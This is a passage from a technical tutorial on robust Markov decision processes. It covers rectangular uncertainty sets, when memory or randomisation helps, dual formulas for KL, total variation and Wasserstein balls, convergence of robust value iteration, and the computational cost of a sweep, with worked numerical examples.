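With the worse value of p, the bracket equals the smaller of x and 1 − x. So no stationary policy can guarantee more than the coin toss, which earns half of γ/(1 − γ²), or 2.37 at γ = 0.9.

The policy that tosses the coin only once and remembers the result reaches the good state after every later visit to the start, so it earns

$$\gamma\Big(\tfrac12+\gamma^2+\gamma^4+\dots\Big)=\gamma\Big(\tfrac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\Big),$$

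or 4.29. No policy can guarantee more, because the first choice has to be a guess.

This advantage disappears if the set is convex, meaning that it also contains every mixture of its kernels. Nature can then choose p = ½, and learning no longer helps the policy. If nature can choose a separate probability for each action, it can make both actions lead to the bad state.

| What nature may choose, once and for all | Type of set | Best guaranteed return (γ = 0.9) | A policy that achieves it |
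|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 or p = 1 | s-rectangular, not convex | 4.29 | Toss a coin once, then use what it revealed |
| Any p from 0 to 1 | s-rectangular, convex | 2.37 | Toss a coin at every visit |
| A separate probability for each action | (s,a)-rectangular | 0 | Any |

Grand-Clément proves general results for closed uncertainty sets. If the set is convex and s-rectangular, some stationary policy is as good as any policy with memory, but it may have to randomise. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, a stationary deterministic policy is enough, even if the set is not convex. In both cases, the planner can guarantee as much by committing to a policy first as by choosing one after seeing nature's kernel. This equality, called strong duality, also means that an optimal robust policy is an ordinary optimal policy for some kernel in the set.

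### Two kinds of game

The two types of rectangular set differ in what nature knows when it chooses the transition probabilities. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature can in effect see the action first, as Ou and Bi explain. With an s-rectangular set, it must choose before the action is drawn, so it knows the policy's action probabilities but not the action itself, as Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) explain in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*.

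Game theorists study both situations as stochastic games, in which two players' choices determine the rewards and the next state. In an (s,a)-rectangular problem, the players take turns, as in chess. The planner gains nothing by randomising, because nature responds after the action is chosen. In an s-rectangular problem, both players move at once, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the planner can benefit from randomising because it makes the action harder to predict.

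The planner seldom needs to mix many actions. In a convex s-rectangular problem, it needs at most one more action in each state than the number of independent directions in which that state's transition probabilities can vary. With a single unknown such as p, two actions are enough. However, the optimal mixing probabilities can be irrational. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with two states, two actions and γ = ½, the optimal probability of choosing one of the actions is √3 − 1, or about 0.73. An algorithm that uses only rational numbers can only approximate this policy, whereas an ordinary decision process with rational inputs always has an optimal policy with rational probabilities.

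### Why no other structure works for all rewards

*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that only s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets permit a state-by-state solution for all possible rewards using dynamic programming, the general name for methods based on Bellman equations. It also shows that the difficulty lies in evaluating a policy, since if dynamic programming can evaluate policies on a given set, it can also find the best stationary policy efficiently.

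In Grand-Clément's version for closed convex sets, the robust Bellman equation gives the right value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors exactly when the set is s-rectangular. The proof relies on simultaneous solvability, which means that a single kernel in the set attains the separate minimum of every state. If the set is not a product, some assignment of rewards violates this condition. The Bellman equation then gives too low a value when γ = 0, so that only the first step counts. The problem with states A and B is an example, where the equation gives 0 instead of ¼.

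Convexity matters here because kernels that are never the unique worst choice don't affect whether the equation holds. Suppose two states each have an unknown probability, and the set contains the four corners, where each probability is 0 or 1, plus the point (½, ½). This set is not s-rectangular, since it lacks (0, ½). Yet a single kernel in the set still attains both states' minima, because one of the four corners is always at least as bad as (½, ½).

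Despite the theorem, a linked set may work for a restricted class of rewards, and an algorithm may solve the problem without the Bellman equation.

### One kernel for good, or a new one at every step

The advantage of memory in the three-state example also depends on p staying fixed. If nature could switch between p = 0 and p = 1 at every visit, observing one transition would not help predict the next, and the guarantee would fall from 4.29 to 2.37. Researchers call nature static if it keeps one kernel throughout and dynamic if it may choose a new one at each step.

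If the uncertainty set is rectangular, a static nature, which fixes one transition kernel, can hurt a stationary policy as much as a dynamic nature, which can change the kernel over time. Iyengar proved this in his paper on robust dynamic programming. It holds because nature's own decision process always has a stationary solution, so nature gains nothing by changing the kernel. If the set is also convex or (s,a)-rectangular, the best worst-case value is the same against both, even when the policy may use memory, because some stationary policy is then optimal. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) build a training method on this equivalence in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*. They caution that in general the best policy against a static nature may not be stationary, and that finding it is NP-hard.

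If the set links states, the equivalence can fail for stationary policies too. A dynamic nature can use one payload in one state and a different payload in the next, which removes the link. The planner then faces the smallest s-rectangular set that contains the original one. This may be appropriate for wind that changes from moment to moment, but it can make the controller unnecessarily cautious for an aircraft whose unknown mass stays nearly constant during a flight.

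Links between states make no difference when the same parameter value is worst in every state. Zouitine and colleagues tested their method on a grid with three corridors, where wind blows the agent back with probability α, α³ or α⁶, depending on the corridor, and α lies between 0 and 0.5. The largest α is worst in all three corridors, so varying α can't make the outcome any worse. Their method, which holds α fixed, converged to the same value as ordinary robust value iteration, which allows α to change.

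### Shared factors and limited deviations

Goyal and Grand-Clement model links through shared factors. They write each next-state distribution as a mixture of r distributions $w_1,\dots,w_r$, called factors:

$$P(\cdot\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^i_{sa}\,w_i .$$

The weights $u^i_{sa}$ are known and the factors are uncertain. In a medical model, each factor might describe a typical course of a disease, with weights that depend on the patient's condition and treatment. This form alone doesn't restrict the uncertainty set, because any set can be written this way with one factor for each state-action pair. Goyal and Grand-Clement therefore also require that nature choose each factor independently of the others, a condition they call r-rectangularity.

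In the factor model, rewards depend only on the current state and action, and each transition distribution is a weighted combination of shared factors. Because the weights are never negative, the worst version of a factor is the one with the lowest expected next-state value, whichever state-action pair uses it. A single choice of factors is therefore worst for every pair at once, so dynamic programming works and a deterministic stationary policy is enough.

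The same argument shows that the links do not raise the guaranteed return. Choosing different versions of a factor for different state-action pairs would not lower the worst-case return, so the robust value is the same as for the larger (s,a)-rectangular set that allows this. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's experiments, the factor-based policy nevertheless did better than one computed from an s-rectangular set, both in the worst case and under the nominal kernel. This was presumably because the s-rectangular set allowed kernels that did not fit the factor model.

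If rewards can depend on the next state, even an uncertainty set with a single factor can require a policy with memory. Suppose that after every state and action, the next state is "blank" with probability ½, "heads" with probability p/2 and "tails" with probability (1 − p)/2, where p can be any number from 0 to 1. In the blank state, the planner bets on heads or tails and earns 1 if the next state matches. Moving between heads and tails in either direction also earns 1.

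A stationary policy that bets on heads with probability x earns an average of x/4 per step if p = 1 and (1 − x)/4 if p = 0, so it can guarantee at most ⅛. A policy that bets on whichever outcome has been more frequent so far eventually earns

$$\frac{\max(p,\,1-p)}{4}+\frac{p(1-p)}{2}$$

per step, which is never less than ¼. Choosing p = ½ would make the bets harder to win, but it would also produce more moves between heads and tails. In an ordinary decision process, the planner could replace each reward by its average over next states. Here that average depends on the unknown kernel, and Grand-Clément warns that such simplifications do not carry over to robust problems in general.

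Another approach, which Mannor, Mebel and Xu proposed in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), limits how often the system can depart from the nominal kernel. The planner adds the number of remaining departures to the state and applies dynamic programming to the enlarged problem. The same researchers later generalised the idea with k-rectangular sets. Whatever nature has chosen in some of the states, at most k different sets of options remain for the others, and the enlarged state records which one applies. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2024 result that k-rectangular and r-rectangular sets are either equivalent to s-rectangular ones or intractable.

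### One ball around the whole kernel

Kumar and colleagues avoid the Bellman equation. Their uncertainty set is a single ball around the entire nominal kernel,

$$\mathcal U_p=\Big\{P:\ \lVert P-\hat P\rVert_p\le\beta,\ \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)=1\Big\},$$

so nature has one budget β to spend across all states and actions. They argue that the usual hardness proof, which turns an integer program with many constraints into a robust problem, does not apply to a set with only one such constraint.

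They first divide the problem. Once nature has decided how much of its budget to spend on each state-action pair, the remaining set is (s,a)-rectangular. For such sets, the worst kernel has a simple form, $\hat P-bk^{\top}$, where b lists the amounts spent and k is a direction of change that all state-action pairs share. In each of them, nature moves probability away from the same valuable next states and towards the same poor ones, and only the amount varies. The worst-case return of a policy then equals

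$$J^\pi-\gamma\max_{b,k}\frac{\langle k,v^\pi\rangle\,\langle d^\pi,b^\pi\rangle}{1+\gamma\langle k,v^\pi_b\rangle}.$$

Everything except b and k comes from the nominal kernel: the return $J^\pi$, the values $v^\pi$, and the discounted frequencies $d^\pi$ of the policy's visits to each state. The vector $b^\pi$ averages the amounts in b over the policy's actions, and $v^\pi_b$ is the value function with these amounts as rewards. The formula shows that nature perturbs the transitions most in states that the policy visits often and from which a perturbation leads to other vulnerable states.

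A binary search finds the size of the loss, halving the remaining error each round. Each round must find the non-negative vector of limited length that a certain matrix stretches most. For p = 2, Kumar and colleagues use an eigenvalue method that takes on the order of S³A³ operations, or about a billion for 128 states and 8 actions. This method approximates the maximum, and finding the exact maximum is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices. The speed of the binary search therefore doesn't prove that exact evaluation is efficient for p = 2. Wang and Si credit the same line of work with a polynomial-time method for p = 1.

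In tests that evaluated a fixed policy with equal computing time, the method found kernels that were much worse for that policy than those found by random sampling. A general-purpose local optimiser did slightly better on average but sometimes got stuck at poor solutions. Kumar and colleagues give a bound of order ε⁻⁸ on the iterations needed to find the best policy, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 256.

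The radius must also be small enough that no probability in the ball becomes negative. If the nominal kernel assigns zero probability to some transitions, as it does for a cart that cannot jump along a corridor, no positive radius meets this condition.

Kumar and colleagues justify the approach by comparing volumes. A rectangular set resembles a cube around the ball, and its corners are kernels with large errors everywhere at once. The ball fills 79% of the cube in two dimensions, 0.25% in ten, and about one part in 40 million in twenty. But the difference in volume exaggerates how much worse the cube's worst case is. If errors in 100 directions each reduce the return equally and independently, the worst corner of the cube reduces it ten times as much as the worst point of the ball.

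### Policies that learn the kernel while they run

Wang and Si allow any links between states but change the objective. They maximise the long-run average reward per step instead of the discounted return, and nature is static. They measure a policy by its regret, the total reward it loses compared with earning the best possible average for the true kernel at every step. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps for every kernel in the set, the loss per step shrinks to zero, so the policy achieves the best possible average whichever kernel nature has chosen. No policy can have a worst-case average above the lowest of these best averages, so every policy with such low regret is robustly optimal.

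Reinforcement learning algorithms with this property already exist. Wang and Si use one whose regret after T steps is roughly √T with high probability. Their theorem requires a guarantee on expected regret, so they restart the algorithm over successive periods, each twice as long as the last. The resulting policy does not have to search the uncertainty set for the worst kernel.

The result requires the kernels to be weakly communicating, which means that every state must be reachable from every other, except for states that the process eventually leaves for good under any stationary policy. Wang and Si give an example where this condition fails. The first action leads permanently either to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step or to one that gives 0, and the two kernels in the set differ in which action leads where. Any policy falls short of the optimum by at least ½ per step on average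 under one of the kernels, because it cannot go back and choose again after learning where its action led, much like a robot that has broken itself.

A policy with a good long-run average can also perform poorly at the start. A learning policy's total shortfall relative to the robust average can grow without limit, for instance as √T, because the policy has to keep exploring. Wang and Si construct a policy that keeps the shortfall below a constant. It follows the best stationary policy for a worst-case kernel while a statistical test compares the observed transitions with that kernel. If the test rejects the kernel, the policy switches to learning for the rest of the period. This version needs the worst-case kernel, which may be hard to compute for a linked set. The results also do not carry over to discounted problems, in which early losses never average out. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps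 carry about 65% of the total weight.

### When a rectangular set is good enough

A planner can always replace a linked set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The resulting guarantee is still valid, but it may be lower than necessary. The replacement does not lower the guarantee in the windy corridors, but in the three-state example, an (s,a)-rectangular replacement reduces it from 4.29 to 0.

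For a convex set, the solution of the rectangular problem includes a kernel against which no policy can earn more than the robust value. If that kernel belongs to the original linked set, the robust value is exact for the linked problem too. If it does not, the planner can see which combination excluded by the linked set it relies on, such as a payload that is heavy on the way up and light on the way down. A linked model is then worth considering, at least if the problem is small or has special structure. Since this check takes much less computation than solving a general linked problem, a rectangular set is usually a sensible place to start.

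The planner can also reduce unnecessary caution by choosing well among policies with the same robust value. Abate and colleagues give an example in which action 1 leads to a rewarding state with probability ξ and action 2 with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and ½. In the worst case ξ is 0 and every policy earns nothing, so all policies tie under the worst-case objective, but action 2 is better for every other ξ. Their algorithm selects a robust policy such that no other policy does at least as well under every model in the uncertainty set and better under at least one. It takes only slightly more computation than robust value iteration.

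## The robust Bellman update, step by step

In an (s,a)-rectangular problem, nature chooses the next-state distribution for each state-action pair from a separate set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$. The robust Bellman update is therefore

$$v_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}P(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v_k(s')\big].$$

The robust update adds only the minimisation to the ordinary update. Each minimisation is called an inner problem, and with 1,000 states and 10 actions, one sweep through the states requires solving 10,000 of them. The worst distributions depend on the current values, so they can change from sweep to sweep. But Grand-Clément points out that they don't depend on the policy, so they can be found before the planner's preferred action is known.

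### Why repeated updates converge

Suppose that two guesses v and w differ by at most d in every state. Take any state-action pair, and let Q be its worst distribution when the values are w. Nature could also choose Q when the values are v, so

$$\min_{P}\sum_{s'} P\,[r+\gamma v]\;\le\;\sum_{s'} Q\,[r+\gamma v]\;\le\;\sum_{s'} Q\,[r+\gamma w]+\gamma d\;=\;\min_{P}\sum_{s'} P\,[r+\gamma w]+\gamma d .$$

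Swapping v and w gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two minima differ by at most γd. Maximizing over actions cannot increase this bound. The robust update is therefore a γ-contraction, like the ordinary one. Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so repeated sweeps converge to the same values from any starting point.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the planner starts from zero, the initial error is at most 1/(1 − γ). Every value is then within ε of its limit after

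$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}$$

sweeps, rounded up. For ε = 0.01, that is 70 sweeps when γ = 0.9 and 922 when γ = 0.99. The radius does not appear in the formula, so a larger uncertainty set doesn't require more sweeps. The extra cost of robustness comes entirely from the inner problems.

The planner can also check convergence directly. If a sweep changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ), the values before that sweep were within ε of the limit. The policy that is best for those values can fall short of the best robust value by up to 2γε/(1 − γ), or 18ε when γ = 0.9. Guaranteeing a policy within 0.01 of the best robust value therefore takes up to 98 sweeps, compared with 70 to bring the values within 0.01 of the limit.

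The proof does not use rectangularity, so the update also converges for uncertainty sets that link the transition probabilities of different states. Its limit may then be lower than the true robust value, as in the problem with states A and B from the previous section.

### One inner problem, four answers

Suppose an action can lead to three next states, with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and current values 10, 6 and 0. No other state has a value below 0. The reward does not depend on the next state, so we can leave it out of the inner problem. The nominal expected next value is 6.8.

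| Uncertainty set | Worst distribution | Expected next value |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal kernel only | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 6.8 |
| Contamination, weight 0.1 | (0.45, 0.27, 0.28) | 6.12 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 5.8 |
| KL, radius 0.05 | (0.372, 0.305, 0.323) | 5.55 |

For the contamination set, the worst-case distribution keeps 90% of the nominal distribution and puts the other 10% on the worst state, so the worst-case expected value is 0.9 × 6.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.12. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021) uses this formula in a learning method that needs no stored transition kernel. This is possible because the formula is linear in the nominal probabilities, so a single observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of it.

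For the total variation ball, nature moves the whole 0.1 from the best state to the worst, which lowers the expected value by 0.1 × 10 = 1. The contamination set lies inside this ball, and its minimum is higher because nature must take probability from all the states in proportion to their nominal probabilities. Total variation is therefore the more conservative choice, since a larger set can only lower the minimum, although Wang and Zou conclude the opposite from the same containment.

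With a larger radius, nature takes all the probability from the most valuable state before taking any from the next. At radius 0.6, it takes all 0.5 from the best state and another 0.1 from the middle one, which leaves an expected value of 1.2. Jiao and Li (2025) write this as a threshold rule in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning*. Transitions to states valued above the threshold go to the worst state instead, transitions to states below it stay the same, and transitions to states exactly at it are redirected with some probability. In the example with radius 0.1, the threshold is 10, and one in five transitions to the best state is redirected to the worst state.

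The choice of set can change which action looks best. Suppose a second action has the same reward and, under the nominal kernel, always leads to the middle state, worth 6. The first action is better under that kernel, 6.8 to 6. It is also better under the total variation set, because nature can send the second action to the worst state a tenth of the time, which reduces its value to 5.4. Under the KL ball, the second action is better because its outcome is certain and its value stays at 6, while the first action's value falls to 5.55.

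### Deriving the KL answer

The KL problem has no rule as simple as "move 0.1 to the worst state". Writing V for the next-state values and δ for the radius, nature solves

$$\min_P\ \sum_{s'}P(s')V(s')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)\le\delta .$$

The derivation replaces the constraint with a price β > 0 for each unit of KL divergence. Define a new distribution by giving each nominal probability a weight that falls exponentially with the value of the state:

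$$Q_\beta(s')=\frac{\hat P(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\beta}}{Z_\beta},\qquad Z_\beta=\sum_{s'}\hat P(s')\,e^{-V(s')/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\ln(Q_\beta/\hat P)=-V/\beta-\ln Z_\beta$. Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives, for any P that assigns no probability outside the nominal support,

$$\sum_{s'} P V+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q_\beta)-\beta\ln Z_\beta .$$

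A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the left side is smallest when P = Q_β, where it equals −β ln Z_β. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) gives an equivalent result under the name "duality formula for variational inference".

If P lies in the ball, then KL(P‖P̂) − δ is at most zero, and so

$$\sum_{s'} PV\;\ge\;\sum_{s'} PV+\beta\big(\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,\hat P)-\delta\big)\;\ge\;-\beta\ln Z_\beta-\beta\delta .$$

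Every β thus gives a lower bound on the worst case. If β is chosen so that Q_β has a KL divergence of exactly δ, both inequalities become equalities at P = Q_β. The best lower bound is then the worst case itself:

$$\min_{P:\,\mathrm{KL}(P\|\hat P)\le\delta}\mathbb E_P[V]\;=\;\sup_{\beta\ge0}\Big\{-\beta\ln\mathbb E_{\hat P}\big[e^{-V/\beta}\big]-\beta\delta\Big\}.$$

At β = 0, the expression is defined as its limit, which is the lowest value among the next states with positive nominal probability. This limit is the worst-case expected value when the radius is large enough for nature to put all the probability on the worst of these states. In the example, that requires a radius of at least ln(1/0.2), or about 1.61.

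For the radius of 0.05, the best β is about 12.9, which gives the three states exponential weights of 0.46, 0.63 and 1. Multiplying these weights by the nominal probabilities and normalizing gives the distribution in the table, with an expected value of 5.55. The best state is now only 1.15 times as likely as the worst, down from 2.5 times under the nominal kernel. The probability of the middle state barely changes.

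When the radius is small, a simple approximation is

$$\mathbb E_{\hat P}[V]-\sqrt{2\delta\,\mathrm{Var}_{\hat P}(V)} .$$

It gives 5.59 in the example. The loss is therefore roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the next value, and doubling the radius increases the loss by only about 41%. An action whose possible next states all have similar values loses little, even if their probabilities are very uncertain.

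*Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2022) credits the dual formula to Hu and Hong (2013), and states it for the highest expected value instead of the lowest. The formula also holds in continuous spaces when the values are bounded. In those spaces, the original problem searches over infinitely many probabilities, while the dual has a single unknown. In *DR-SAC*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025) apply the formula to robot control, with one β for each state-action pair. They prove that their update, which also rewards random behaviour, is still a γ-contraction for any fixed policy.

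A planner can also fix β in advance instead of setting a radius. The update then uses −β ln E[exp(−V/β)], which *Dynamic Programming* identifies with risk-sensitive preferences under the nominal kernel. This is an example of the link between risk aversion and worst-case kernels mentioned in the first section.

### Duals for total variation and Wasserstein balls

Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, give the total variation dual as

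$$\max_{\mu\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\hat P}[V-\mu]-\delta\,\big(\max(V-\mu)-\min(V-\mu)\big)\Big\},$$

where μ is a list of non-negative reductions, one for each state. With no reductions, the formula gives 6.8 − 0.1 × 10 = 5.8, which is already the right answer for a radius of 0.1. At radius 0.6, no reductions would give 0.8, which is too low. Reducing the best value from 10 to 6 gives 4.8 − 0.6 × 6 = 1.2, as before.

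It is enough to consider reductions that cap all values at some level τ, so the dual again has only one unknown:

$$\max_{\tau}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\hat P}[\min(V,\tau)]-\delta\,(\tau-\min V)\Big\}.$$

The best τ is the threshold in Jiao and Li's rule. Besides τ, the formula requires the lowest value of any state, including states that the action never reaches under the nominal kernel. The update for contamination sets also requires this minimum. In a finite problem, the planner finds it once per sweep and uses it for every state-action pair. With continuous states, finding it requires a separate search, and a single state whose value is wrongly estimated as very low can affect every update.

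For a Wasserstein ball, nature pays for moving probability according to the distance, so the planner also needs to know how far apart the states are. The dual for distances raised to the power ℓ is

$$\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{-\lambda\delta^{\ell}+\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat P}\Big[\inf_y\big(V(y)+\lambda\,d(s',y)^{\ell}\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here λ sets the penalty for moving probability, which grows with the distance moved. For each nominal next state s′, the formula selects the state y that is worst after accounting for the penalty for moving there from s′.

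Suppose the three states in the example lie on a line, with the middle state 1 metre from the best and the worst 2 metres beyond the middle. Let ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.1 metres. Each unit of probability moved from the best state to the middle one lowers the expected value by 4 per metre. The reduction is 3.3 per metre from the best to the worst, and 3 per metre from the middle to the worst. Nature therefore uses all of δ on the first move, and the expected value falls to 6.4. In the dual, the optimal multiplier is λ = 4, at which no move lowers the value by more than λ times the distance. The formula then gives 6.8 − 4 × 0.1 = 6.4.

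The planner must repeat the search over y for every next state and every value of the dual multiplier it tries. In a finite problem, it can check every y. With continuous states and a neural network as the value function, the search objective can have many local minima. The KL dual avoids both this search and the minimum over all states, because it uses only the values of next states that the nominal kernel can produce.

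### Which way approximations err

A planner who cannot solve the inner problem exactly can approximate its minimum from above or below. Any distribution in the uncertainty set gives an expected value at or above the minimum, so a search over distributions that stops early gives an estimate that is too optimistic. The dual objective is at or below the minimum for every allowed value of the dual variable, so choosing that value poorly makes the estimate too pessimistic. The table shows both effects for the KL ball of radius 0.05.

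| β | KL divergence of Q_β | Expected value under Q_β | Dual formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.020 | 6.02 | 5.42 |
| 12.9 | 0.050 | 5.55 | 5.55 |
| 8 | 0.135 | 4.71 | 5.39 |

At β = 20, the reweighted distribution is inside the ball but is not the worst one there. Its expected value is 6.02, whereas the first action's true worst case is 5.55, so a planner who relied on it would wrongly prefer the first action to the certain 6. The dual formula gives 5.42, which is below the true worst case and therefore still a valid guarantee. At β = 8, the reweighted distribution is outside the ball, so its expected value of 4.71 is the worst case for a larger uncertainty set. The dual formula still gives a valid lower bound at this β.

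Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use this difference to argue for the dual. They say that methods that search for a bad kernel usually compare a finite number of candidates, and that the worst distribution may lie between them. For instance, the worst total variation distribution in the example, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), is also inside the KL ball, but its value of 5.8 is 0.25 above the KL minimum.

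Kim and Sreenath add that searching over candidates can make policies too conservative. This can happen only if some candidates lie outside the uncertainty set, as they can when an implementation draws m next states and uses the lowest of their values. Using only the lowest value puts all the probability on one of m equally weighted samples, which takes a KL divergence of ln m. For ten samples that is 2.3, far beyond a radius of 0.05. In the example, ten samples include the worst state about 89% of the time, so this shortcut would usually give 0 instead of 5.55.

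Small errors in β have little effect on the result because the dual formula is flat around its maximum. Kim and Sreenath prove that the error in the update grows only with the square of the error in their dual variable, which is 1/β. Using β = 14 instead of 12.9 lowers the answer by less than 0.005, while using β = 20 lowers it by 0.13.

Errors in the inner problem also accumulate over the sweeps. If every inner answer is too high by up to e, the final values can be too high by up to γe/(1 − γ), or 9e when γ = 0.9. An error of 0.25 at every state-action pair could then overstate the robust value by about 2.3. Because raising next-state values never lowers the result of an update, optimistic inner answers never produce values below the true robust values, and pessimistic ones never produce values above them. This assumes that the planner computes the expectation in the dual exactly, since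 estimating it from a few samples adds errors in either direction.

### When nature chooses for all actions together

In an s-rectangular problem, the planner cannot minimise for each action separately, and the best response may be to randomise. The update becomes

$$v_{k+1}(s)=\max_{\phi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P_s}\;\sum_a\phi(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v_k(s')\big],$$

where φ gives the probability of each action. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* uses a common form of s-rectangular set, in which the deviations for all the actions in a state share a budget equal to the number of actions times the radius.

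Take the two actions from the example, with a total variation radius of 0.1 and so a shared budget of 0.2. If nature spends the whole budget on the action that the planner takes, the first action falls from 6.8 to 4.8 and the second from 6 to 4.8. If nature spends it on the other action, the planner gets the full 6.8 or 6. The expected next values form a small matrix game:

| | Nature spends on action 1 | Nature spends on action 2 |
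|---|---|---|
| Planner takes action 1 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Planner takes action 2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

Either action alone guarantees only 4.8. Taking the first with probability 0.375 guarantees 5.55, which matches the KL answer only by coincidence. Nature's best reply to this optimal mix is to split its budget, putting 0.125 on the first action and 0.075 on the second.

The objective is linear in each of φ and the transition probabilities when the other is held fixed, so general methods for such max-min problems apply, and faster ones exist for particular distances. The contraction proof carries over almost unchanged, so the number of sweeps stays the same and only the work in each state increases.

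The s-rectangular update gives the same result for a non-convex set as for its convex hull, because a linear function has the same minimum over both. If the set is not convex, repeated updates therefore give the best stationary policy, but a policy with memory can do better, as in the three-state example where p is either 0 or 1.

### Without discounting

Some tasks, such as managing a queue or a warehouse, have no natural discount factor, and the planner cares about the average reward per step. Setting γ = 1 does not change the inner problem. *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2025), for instance, uses the same KL dual. But with the earlier convergence argument, we can now prove only that an update does not increase the largest error. If the planner adds 5 to every value, the update returns values that are 5 higher, so an error that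 is the same in every state never shrinks, whichever norm we use to measure it.

The values also grow without limit, since each sweep adds another step of reward. The usual remedy is to separate this growth from the differences between states, by looking for values u and an average reward g that satisfy

$$\max_{\phi}\min_{P\in\mathcal P_s}\sum_a\phi(a)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+u(s')\big]=u(s)+g$$

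in every state. Only the differences between the values of u matter, so Xu and colleagues subtract the value of one fixed state-action pair after every update. They prove that the update does contract if errors are measured in a way that ignores constants. The proof assumes that under every policy and every kernel in the set, the process can get from any state to any other and does not move in a fixed cycle.

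The three-state example from the first section breaks the second condition, because the process returns to the start state every second step. When p is between 0.3 and 0.9, tossing a coin is best. In that case, if all values start at zero and there is no discounting, the difference between the start state's value and the bad state's alternates between 0 and 0.5 and never converges. The average reward is still well defined, at ¼ per step.

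A worst kernel may also not exist when the return is a long-run average. Grand-Clément and colleagues give an example with one action, a start state that pays 0, and two final states that pay −1 and 0 per step for ever. Nature chooses the probability α of leaving the start state at each step, and can send at most a fraction 1 − α of these departures to the final state that pays −1. For a given α > 0, the worst long-run average is therefore −(1 − α), which falls towards −1 as α shrinks. At α = 0.01 the average is −0.99, but at α = 0 the process never leaves the start state and the average jumps to 0, so no kernel attains −1. With discounting, a closed uncertainty set always contains a worst kernel, because the return changes continuously with the kernel.

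The type of rectangularity also matters more than it does with discounting. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that closed (s,a)-rectangular sets still have an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. S-rectangular sets, even convex ones, may have no optimal policy, or only one that changes over time.

A common way to avoid these problems is to solve a discounted problem with γ close to 1 and multiply its values by 1 − γ. If the equation for u and g has a solution, the result differs from g by at most (1 − γ) times the difference between the largest and smallest values of u. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* gives conditions for a solution to exist. For total variation and Wasserstein balls, any positive radius is enough because nature can then move the process from any state towards any other. For KL balls, the nominal kernel must be weakly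 communicating, and the radius must be small enough that nature cannot remove any transition.

This approach takes more sweeps. If the values of u differ by up to 10, getting within 0.01 of the average reward requires γ = 0.999. By the formula above, computing the discounted values accurately enough to add at most another 0.01 of error then takes about 4,600 sweeps, each with a full set of inner problems.

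## Exact algorithms for finite problems and their running times

A robust problem needs no more sweeps than an ordinary one, so the extra running time depends on how quickly the planner can solve the inner problems. For L1 balls and several other common sets, specialised algorithms make a robust sweep almost as fast as an ordinary one.

### The cost of one sweep

In a problem with S states and A actions per state, the ordinary update for each state-action pair multiplies each of the S next-state values by its probability and adds up the products. A sweep over all pairs takes about AS² operations, or ten million for 1,000 states and 10 actions.

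The simplest way to make the sweep robust is to solve each inner problem with a general-purpose solver. For L1 balls and interval sets, the inner problem is a linear program, which minimises a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2020), in *Partial Policy Iteration for L_1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, report that the worst-case running time of general linear-programming algorithms grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of states. With 1,000 states, that is about 10¹² operations for each of the 10,000 inner problems in a sweep.

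The worst-case distribution in a total variation ball can be found without a solver, by moving probability from the most valuable next states to the least valuable one. Sorting the next states by value takes about S log S operations, and one pass through the sorted list is enough to move the probability. If rewards don't depend on the next state, the ranking is the same for every state-action pair, so the planner can sort once per sweep.

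| Method | Operations in one sweep | With 1,000 states and 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary update | AS² | 10⁷ |
| Robust, one sort per sweep | AS² + S log S | 10⁷ |
| Robust, one sort per inner problem | AS² log S | 10⁸ |
| Robust, general linear-programming solver | AS⁵ | 10¹⁶ |

At a billion operations per second, the first sweep in the table takes a hundredth of a second and the last takes almost four months. The four-month figure is a worst-case bound. Solvers usually finish far sooner, but they still have to run 10,000 times per sweep.

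Most real problems are also sparser than this count assumes. If each action can lead to only 20 next states, the ordinary sweep takes 200,000 operations. Sorting is faster too, because it only has to include those 20 states and the worst state overall.

### Sorting and following the radius

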